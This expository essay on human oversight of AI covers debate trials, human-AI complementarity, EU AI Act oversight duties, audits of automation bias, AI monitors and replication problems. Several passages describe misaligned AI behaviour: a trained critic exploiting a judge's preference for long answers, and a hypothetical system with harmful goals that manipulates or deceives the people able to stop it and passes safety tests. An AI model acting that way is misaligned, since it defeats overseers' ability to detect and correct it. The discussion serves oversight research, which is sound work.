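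Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of only four stories, so the two in which the honest side went first may just have been easier. The average, 52%, is barely better than chance. The task was hard because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers most often suspected. No group judged the stories without a debate, so the trial can't show whether the arguments helped.

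People who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on motive or opportunity. People who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for others. Careful judges may simply be better at both, but a trial could test whether giving randomly assigned judges a checklist that directs them to physical evidence improves their accuracy.

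*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) shows that a model can learn to exploit a judge's weakness during training. One model criticised another's answers, and a weaker AI model judged. In early runs the critic soon dominated by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Length also had the largest estimated effect on Liu's human judges, 11.1 points, though that estimate narrowly missed significance. Carro's debaters had at most 100 words per turn and had not been trained against human judges, so their results may be better than a developer would get after months of optimisation.

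### Do more judges help?

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this helps in 1785. In his *jury theorem*, each judge has the same chance *p* of being right on a question with two possible answers, and the judges err independently. With eleven judges, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance of exactly *k* right verdicts is

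C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*)

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges from eleven. If *p* is 60%, the chances of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 right verdicts are 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%. They add up to about 75%. If *p* is 40%, the same sum gives about 25%. A vote therefore helps judges who are better than chance and harms those who are worse, much as Irving and Askell expected of debate.

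The calculation fails if judges share a bias. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority of eleven is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge. A milder bias can do more harm. Suppose half of the questions are straightforward and each judge gets 80% of them right, while the other half contain a tempting wrong answer and each judge gets only 40% right. One judge still averages 60%.

| Number of judges | Always 60% right, independent | Always 40% right, independent | 80% right on half the questions, 40% on the rest |
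|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

In the last column, a large panel gets almost every straightforward question right and almost every tempting one wrong, so it is less accurate than a single judge. A preference for agreement, or any style of argument that persuades most people, could have the same effect on a large pool of raters.

Real groups are, at best, modestly more accurate than individual judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's post-debate verdicts into group votes, 62.5% of the votes were right, or 65.3% when weighted by confidence. Group votes before the debates were right less than half the time, but individual judges also improved, to about 61%, so most of the gain came from reading the debates. Talking for up to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

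The harm from shared errors is clearer in the AI panels. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. After discussion, accuracy in seven-member panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop within the range of chance, while accuracy in panels of different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions about whom to imitate, so the benefit may not come from the models alone.

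Many oversight proposals divide a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a person can judge each part correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that experts will still disagree about how to judge some parts, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming. Reports can then agree because they share a mistaken judgment, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right. The same problem arises when analysts use the same agent.

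### Combining human and AI judgments

Copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so people may be more useful because they make different ones. *Complementarity* means that a person and an AI system together judge better than the better of the two alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, they usually did not. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested for complementarity on the kinds of judgments that overseers and raters make. Its 3,957 questions included whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying and whether a factual claim was true. At least three people from a pool of 416 answered each question, and their most common answer became the committee's answer. The table compares the committee's answers with those of Anthropic's model Sonnet.

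| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committee was right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would score 78.0%, which is the AI's score plus the 12.7% of questions that only the committee got right. People's errors also differed more from a model's errors than a second model's did. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would score only 74.9% on the questions held back for testing, compared with 78% to 79% for choosing perfectly between people and either model.

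The 78.0% is an upper limit that is unrealistic to expect in practice. Some right answers are lucky guesses, and on yes-or-no questions, guessing alone would correct about half of the AI's errors. The study also left out tests on which models already did well, so people had more errors to correct than they would in many ordinary tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study with different tasks, found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Combining the two raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone.

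Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping the raters. One showed the model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other split the question into parts, and the model filled in those it was confident about. The committee's overall accuracy barely changed with the three answers (61.7%) and rose slightly with the divided questions (64.5%). Accuracy improved on questions the AI got right but fell on those it got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6% with the three answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions. When a detailed plan was unsafe, committees recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it.

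The way raters were assigned to these conditions does not establish cause, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, two details make it plausible that the help had an effect. On a lie-detection test, when the model's first choice was wrong but the list included the right answer, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right answer. On one set of factual questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

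Another approach keeps the two judgments separate and uses software to choose between them. To do better than always choosing the AI's judgment, the software needs some evidence of which judgment is right in each case. Shi and colleagues mostly used confidence, and tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than the better of the committee and the AI.

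Confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones reliably enough. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time, and agreement within the committee was higher for it 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raters who had worked through the divided questions also became more confident, so the software chose their answers more often, even though the help had made them less likely to correct the AI.

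A developer who pays for human ratings can therefore end up training a model on its own errors, approved by a person. Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without the model's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance on the AI in the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They also suggest asking for the rater's judgment first, though that failed to protect the doctors with the faulty heart-sound aid. They want both methods tested on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because raters would never see those answers if software sent them only the cases the AI was unsure about.

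## Laws that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Organisations that use these systems will have less choice about oversight than companies that train AI models, which can mostly decide for themselves how carefully people check their models. Unusually for a law, the Act also requires that overseers know about a psychological bias called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

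### What Article 14 requires

The Act calls the company that develops an AI system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. For the scan-reading tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

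- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- "remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

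A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Medical devices are among those products, so the later date would probably apply to the hospital's tool. The National Law Review reports that the earlier date was 2 August 2026 until an amendment postponed it in July 2026.

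The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

### Who must counter automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They mainly criticize the Act for giving the duty to address this bias to the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but a deployer such as a hospital controls its staff's workload and training.

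Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty, because the competence and training that Article 26 requires should include knowledge of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so a court could disagree.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that a provider would have to do more to comply than put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, since Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

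There is limited evidence that awareness of automation bias reduces errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, training on automation bias reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors. The "remain aware" clause applies particularly to systems that give recommendations, where commission errors occur, so it at least covers the kind of error that awareness seems to reduce. The literacy duty has even less support, because the trial in which ChatGPT misled AI-trained physicians did not include an untrained comparison group.

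Naming only one bias may also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider worried about automation bias could make its system express doubt so often that overseers reject many correct outputs. This would harm the deployer and anyone who lost a loan or a job because an overseer overruled a correct recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may accept some of these errors to keep humans in charge of decisions.

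### How would anyone prove a breach?

A regulator would struggle to show that an overseer was unaware of automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong approval doesn't prove bias either, since the overseer may have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions made under different conditions, but recreating a hospital's decisions as an experiment after an accident would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and check the logs for decisions made suspiciously fast.

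Sometimes nobody can say what the overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's rule. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably think the gap was due to chance. EU discrimination law relies less on statistics and more on context, so a judge might apply another standard. If the recruiter approves the list, it is hard to tell whether they deferred to the tool or disagreed with the rule.

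Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the forthcoming standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their methods as evidence accumulates. This is more flexible than writing one remedy into law, but research on several remedies, such as making overseers accountable, gives conflicting results. They also consider testing each oversight arrangement directly, which they call a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Planting errors for overseers to catch, as airports do to test security screeners, might be cheaper.

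Article 14 may not apply to some systems. Even in an area such as education or credit, the Act does not treat a system as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. One ground for this exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Automation bias is a reason to doubt a provider's claim to the exemption, because people may follow a system that was meant only to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to consider this bias before claiming the exemption.

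Complying with Article 14 may not satisfy the EU's data protection law either, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can count as an automated decision if it largely determines whether a lender grants a loan. This holds even if an employee has the formal power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore appoint a trained overseer who knows about automation bias and still be making automated decisions under the law.

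### When an overseer makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. For example, Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions based on facial recognition.

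Green starts from the evidence that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an algorithm that critics call inaccurate and biased. The law allows it as long as an official reviews each decision. Appointing an official doesn't improve the algorithm, but it makes the critics' objection much less persuasive. If the official misses an error and somebody loses their benefits, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

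The evidence supports the first step if "reliably" means catching nearly every error. But a reviewer who misses 40% of errors still stops 60%, so an unreliable overseer may be much better than none. The claim about legitimacy depends on what governments would do without the option of adding an overseer. The requirement makes things worse if an agency would have abandoned the algorithm, but helps if the agency would have used it anyway. A survey of policy documents cannot show which is more common.

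Green would still let agencies use algorithms with human reviewers, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, regardless of who oversaw it.

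This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system, which can commission tests that an individual official cannot. The drawback is that existing human decisions don't have to pass such tests. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do, so waiting a long time for proof could also harm people.

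### Appeals, dignity and accountability

There are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, and they apply even where the AI is more accurate than its overseer. Green acknowledges that just treatment sometimes requires ethical judgment about someone's particular circumstances, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Automated decisions can also deprive people of a fair chance to inspect and challenge an authority's decisions about them.

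Appeals also avoid some of the problems of monitoring. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions about benefits and wrongly refuses 200 people. If 100 of them appeal, along with 98 people whose decisions were correct, about half of the appeals concern real errors, compared with 2% of all decisions. The reviewer no longer has to stay alert for rare errors, and also hears the claimant's side, which the algorithm may never have had.

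The other 100 people who were wrongly refused get no help from this process. Some may not know that they can appeal, or that an algorithm was involved. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Appeals also don't help when the harm is irreversible, as when a patient dies from a missed bleed.

A right to human review protects dignity and accountability only if the reviewer considers the case. A person who is refused benefits gains little if an official confirms the refusal in ten seconds. Dignity and accountability are therefore reasons to give people a real hearing, but they are not evidence that having a person in the process makes it safe.

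### Twelve assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected cases in which oversight failed. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve common but mistaken assumptions about automated decisions and the people who supervise them. The table gives six.

| Assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| If a person has the final say, the decision isn't automated | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of whether a suspect would reoffend |
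| Overseers have the authority to decide | Outside advisers to England's exam regulator could not change an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted |
| Overseers have the means to override | Advisers at Polish job centres had too much work and unclear rules, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence |
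| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Australian officials with targets for volume sent out automated debt notices without proper review |

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails. Awareness of automation bias would have achieved little in some of them, such as the Polish case, where an adviser's manager forbade overrides.

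An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the point about intentions. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination and others with recommendations from a system without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

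The Uber case illustrates Green's concern about blame. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, although American accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. The driver was plainly at fault, but the company had assigned one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over. The EDPS recommends that investigators examine the system's design, procedures and workload before blaming the overseer.

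Its other remedies include enough time for each review, protection for staff who overrule the system, training on real failures, planted test items and regular outside audits. An audit should check how often overseers simply agree with the system. In Spain, auditors found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with the rate at which users approve an agent's actions, that figure alone cannot show whether the officers were careless or the tool was usually right.

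The EDPS also suggests having a second person check important decisions, as the AI Act requires for biometric identification. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of errors get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and so misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, 32% get through. Skitka's two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. The separate checks that the AI Act requires should work better than a shared check, though two people who see the same misleading match may still make the same mistake.

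### What American states say about overreliance

Many US states have set up committees to study AI before they legislate. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports of 18 such committees with research on AI risks.

| Risk | Mentioned in research | Mentioned in state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 27% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
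| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

Lawmakers seem about as likely as researchers to mention overreliance, since the difference between the two groups is less than one report. Lawmakers pay much less attention to the loss of human agency, which only one report mentions.

The comparison is rough. Migineishvili and colleagues describe the research as coming from HCI and related fields, but it consists of 65 documents in the AI Risk Repository, which draws heavily on AI ethics and governance. The repository selects documents that classify risks, so they naturally mention more risks than a committee that also has to discuss jobs and public services. The percentages also count a passing remark the same as a whole chapter.

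Georgia's committee wanted to encourage systems with a "human in the loop", particularly in sensitive sectors, and New Jersey's told agencies to keep people actively involved when using generative AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found that many of the committees' recommendations were too vague to put into practice. A state can recognise that people rely too much on AI and still prescribe human oversight as the safeguard, without asking whether the person overseeing the system can do the job.

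### What would show that people are in control?

In November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The proposed agreement would ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.

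The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, is due to propose standards. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A promise of permanent human control therefore needs a test of whether people have that control.

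Human intervention prevents harm only if someone notices the problem, decides to act, acts in time and has a stop mechanism that works. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones have succeeded, all four succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). An inspector who tested only the stop mechanism would therefore overestimate the protection.

A standard could require developers to run unannounced drills in which an AI system appears to do something dangerous, and to report how often people stop it in time. It would also have to set a minimum number of drills. To be 95% confident that overseers miss fewer than one dangerous action in 100, a developer would need about 300 drills with no misses, since overseers who miss one in 100 would have a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). A perfect record over 20 drills would show only that the miss rate is probably below 14%.

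## Should the behavioural sciences shape AI safety research?

A drill that tests whether people can stop a dangerous AI system in time is an experiment on human behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety depends on such experiments. They also disagree about whether psychologists and HCI researchers should help choose the research questions or only answer those set by AI researchers.

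### Experiments on the people who supervise AI

Supporters of such experiments base their case on *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Developers align models partly through human judgments, so models can learn people's mistakes. Irving and Askell called for social scientists for this reason. Irving is now chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund alignment research and attract people from other disciplines.

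Cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, think and decide, is one of those disciplines. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes several problems for the field to work on, starting with raters' systematic errors. This is a scalable oversight problem because the raters know less than the model. A developer could give more weight to confident raters, or let raters discuss an answer before they score it. Raters could also spend longer on each answer, but they would then produce fewer ratings, and it is unclear whether the time per answer or the number of ratings matters more. Non-experts sometimes use a human expert's tone or crispness to judge whether to trust them, so UK AISI also asks whether similar cues exist for AI.

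UK AISI also wants people to try out oversight methods that AI systems can't yet carry out well. Experiments with human debaters at OpenAI have already shown that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous words, or by building long arguments with a flaw that was hard to find. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed *cross-examination* to deal with the ambiguity. A debater questions a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. That copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it can't choose a definition to avoid it. People can't be copied, so experiments with human debaters can only approximate this method.

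The agenda also covers auditors, who investigate when an automated monitor flags an AI system's behaviour as suspicious. They may face difficulties that testing the monitor alone would not reveal. They may have to review unfamiliar code, and nearly everything they look at may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Some material may also be too sensitive for them to read, so software would have to remove or paraphrase parts of it without hiding the problem.

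For the work on raters, UK AISI assumes that someone could in principle establish the quality of any AI output. This assumption makes the experiments easier to score. It fits a program with a hidden bug, but not the decisions in Anthropic's trial, where experts chose between two defensible methods.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project's first grants. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from a total budget of £27 million. The grantees work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but the announcement gives no figures for each field. The three projects it describes in detail are an AI system designed to be safe, economic theory about rules and incentives for AI, and a more predictable way to train models, none of which is an experiment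 on people.

Irving argued for bringing outside disciplines into alignment in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Researchers have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. Irving hoped that a few ideas from other disciplines might transform the field, much as a few core ideas made public-key cryptography possible. This is a good reason to try many disciplines, but it supports complexity theory and physics as much as psychology.

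### Rethinking the goal

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) saw a larger role for HCI than helping developers collect better ratings. She accepted that HCI researchers could help with such work, for example by designing the screen on which raters compare answers. But she thought that other fields, such as decision science, probably had more relevant research, and that machine learning researchers could often solve such problems themselves.

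Hullman compared HCI researchers to consulting statisticians. When a client wants a clever technique for extracting an answer from messy data, the statistician's most useful advice may be to collect different data. HCI researchers can similarly find out what people need before anyone builds a system, and they expect different groups to want different things. For example, designers of a tool for displaying data on disease outbreaks assumed that it should show statistical uncertainty. They learned that the bigger problem was data quality, which varied from place to place in ways that only the health experts knew.

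A developer might ask an HCI researcher to make an AI agent's permission prompts easier to approve. The researcher might find that users can't judge the commands and need to approve something else, such as a plan that lists any irreversible actions. The developer would then have to change the agent as well as the prompt.

Hullman didn't expect machine learning researchers to seek such advice, because collaboration would be slow and their field was moving quickly. Hullman therefore argued that HCI researchers should learn machine learning well enough to make concrete suggestions and publish them where machine learning researchers will read them. This is realistic about who has influence, but it favours HCI researchers who have the time and money to retrain for years.

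Some cognitive scientists also question the goals of alignment. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that human values are hard to observe, vary between cultures and change over time. They ask what an AI system should aim for given this, and how alignment should respond if talking to AI changes people's values. These questions go beyond making raters more accurate. If a chatbot gradually makes its users value agreement more than honesty, a perfect record of their preferences will not show that anything has gone wrong.

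Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety make sense only for a particular use of a model. For example, a phishing email may contain a deadline reminder and a request to open a link. The harmful part is the linked website, which may never appear in the model's input. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

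A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, so a general rule is unhelpful. The difference is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the purpose.

Their essay gives only limited support to a larger role for behavioural science. It is mainly about misuse and excludes overreliance. Moving a defence out of the model also doesn't necessarily make it a matter for psychologists, since an email scanner is a technical measure too. Kasneci and Kasneci apply the argument more directly to overreliance.

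### Is there work for social scientists?

Someone can accept that AI safety needs behavioural research and still advise most social scientists to do something else. In 2022 sceptics within the AI safety community pointed out that Irving and Askell had described a very specific job, working with machine learning researchers to run experiments on people. It suited someone with a doctorate in cognitive science or neuroscience who could also program, and by one estimate at most two such jobs opened each year. One applicant for a post at DeepMind faced early questions about neural networks and coding, but none about experiments on people.

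An economist or anthropologist who could not program therefore had little chance of contributing. Surveys of AI researchers offered some work, but the field needed only a limited number. On this view, most social scientists would do more good by moving into technical research if they had the skills. Otherwise they could work in AI governance, run AI safety organisations, or recruit and teach others.

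This argument is about where one more person would be most useful. It doesn't imply that the research is unimportant, since a field can badly need ten psychologists and still have no work for an eleventh. But it is based on a fixed number of jobs, and funders can create more.

Opportunities for behavioural scientists in AI safety do seem to have grown since 2022. UK AISI has a cognitive scientist on its alignment team, and one of its research directors is a professor of cognitive neuroscience. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to a Stanford project in psychology and computer science that asks people to judge whether AI agents are helping or hindering each other. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Canada's AI safety institute is funding a project on AI literacy and reliable information. The project's members include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who ran the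 trial in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also run large experiments on users.

These examples suggest that two openings a year is now too low an estimate, but they don't show how many exist. Competition is also strong, with the Alignment Project funding about 7% of its applicants across all fields. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, despite an earlier promise of a second round that summer, but expects to offer other academic grants. A psychologist who can program and design a large experiment has better prospects than in 2022, but the sceptics' advice may still be right for many others.

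### Can better interfaces help against harmful goals?

In a comment on Hullman's essay, one reader described a powerful AI system that nobody fully understands. Part of it has acquired a goal that conflicts with human goals, and it is clever enough to manipulate people to achieve that goal. The reader could not see how a better interface would help. Interfaces might even be a weak point, because such a system could try to deceive anyone with the power to stop it.

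Hullman replied that HCI covers much more than the interface, but did not expect it to solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment. A stronger reply is that people still have to judge the evidence that a system's goals are safe. As Irving argued in the 2025 talk, even methods for looking inside a model need a human judgment about which behaviour is good or bad.

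How much those judgments matter depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose one model in ten has harmful goals, and developers release any model whose test results reviewers approve. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time. Careful reviewers approve only models that pass, while careless reviewers also approve 30% of models that fail. The table shows what share of the approved models would have harmful goals.

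| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Test that 10% of harmful models pass | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Test that 90% of harmful models pass | 9.5% | 9.7% |

Careful reviewers barely reduce the risk if most harmful models can pass the test, whereas careless reviewers more than triple the risk if the test is good. The objection is therefore right that research on people can't replace a way of detecting harmful goals. But such research becomes more valuable as the technical tests improve, because reviewers then have more useful evidence that they could fail to use.

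### Can AI monitors replace human ones?

Another objection is that people won't need to supervise AI for much longer, because other AI systems will do it better. Anthropic's test of Claude Code supports this for routine approvals, because the automated check stopped dangerous commands far more often than the paid testers did.

UK AISI replies that any disruptive response to an automated filter's warning will eventually need a person to confirm it. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 89% of the dangerous actions, the rate in Anthropic's test, and wrongly flags one safe action in a thousand will produce 89 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Shutting down an agent after each alarm would stop much useful work, so somebody has to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

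The monitor has still made the auditor's job much easier. Only one in 10,000 of all the actions was dangerous, but about one in 12 of the flagged actions is. People are better at finding things that appear more often, and a thousand alarms take less time to check than a million actions. But most alarms are false, so auditors may still learn to dismiss them.

Somebody must also check that the monitor works. This is easier than live supervision, because developers can test the monitor in advance, without time pressure, on actions they know to be dangerous. But people choose those test actions and decide what counts as dangerous, so the monitor may miss the same dangers they do. Irving noted that researchers who automate human feedback still spot-check the data and the model's outputs, which leaves room for their own biases.

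The objection is therefore a good argument against employing people to approve routine actions, but it doesn't show that human judgment will stop mattering. If one team validates a monitor that a thousand companies use, the team's mistakes will affect far more people than a single tired user's mistakes would.

### Do the findings last?

Behavioural research also has problems with replication. In 2015 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. Among the repeats, 25% of those in social psychology and 50% of those in cognitive psychology were significant. Overall, the effects were on average about half as large as in the originals.

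Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the repeats had used quite different methods or participants from the originals. But better-designed repeats were also disappointing. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals' on average. Thirteen succeeded, and the average effect was again about half the original.

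If an effect is half as large as researchers expected, they need about four times as many participants to detect it. Researchers who expect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true difference is 0.2, the same experiment has only a 29% chance, and they would need about 400 people in each group to get back to 80%. When a small experiment finds such an effect, it usually exaggerates its size, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance.

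Some psychological findings are more reliable than others. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated experiments on 13 effects with 36 groups of participants. Anchoring was stronger than in the original experiments. Two experiments on subtle cues failed to replicate, including one meant to show that a glimpse of the American flag makes people more conservative. Among the findings that matter for AI, people's tendency to miss rare targets has appeared in both laboratories and real breast screening, but the experiment on politeness to a desktop computer failed to replicate almost 30 years later. Developers should rely more on large effects that appear in several settings than on a single experiment with a borderline result.

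AI adds a further difficulty, because the system under study keeps changing. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run *human uplift studies*, experiments that measure how much people's performance changes when they have access to AI. Such a study might test whether a chatbot helps novices with the laboratory work needed for a biological weapon. Developers and governments increasingly use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

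The experts reported that a model could change halfway through an experiment. One said that while researchers were preparing a cybersecurity study, a publicly available model began to refuse many more requests after an update they could not reverse. In a study lasting several months, early and late participants may in effect use different systems.

The comparison group is also hard to control. In a drug trial, people who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere, but almost anyone with internet access can use a chatbot. Suppose AI raises people's scores by 20 points, but 30% of the comparison group secretly use it and benefit just as much. The experiment will show a gain of only 14 points. In a study of whether a model helps people make weapons, this error would make the model look safer than it is.

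Results also go out of date. A researcher can rerun a computerised test on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a human uplift study means recruiting new people. By then, people may have become better at using AI, so a different result may not be due to the new model. The studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

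The experts suggested several remedies. AI companies could keep a fixed version of a model available until a study ends. Researchers could lend the comparison group computers that block chatbots, or let its members report chatbot use afterwards without penalty. Companies often release products in stages, and could work with academics to compare people who get access early with those who get it late. AI agents could also take part in pilot studies to find badly designed tasks, although they don't behave like people and couldn't replace human participants in the main experiment.

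Paskov and colleagues spoke to only one person from an AI company, and three of the 16 studies will probably remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. The interviews are good evidence of which problems arise but not of how common they are, and the paper doesn't test the remedies.

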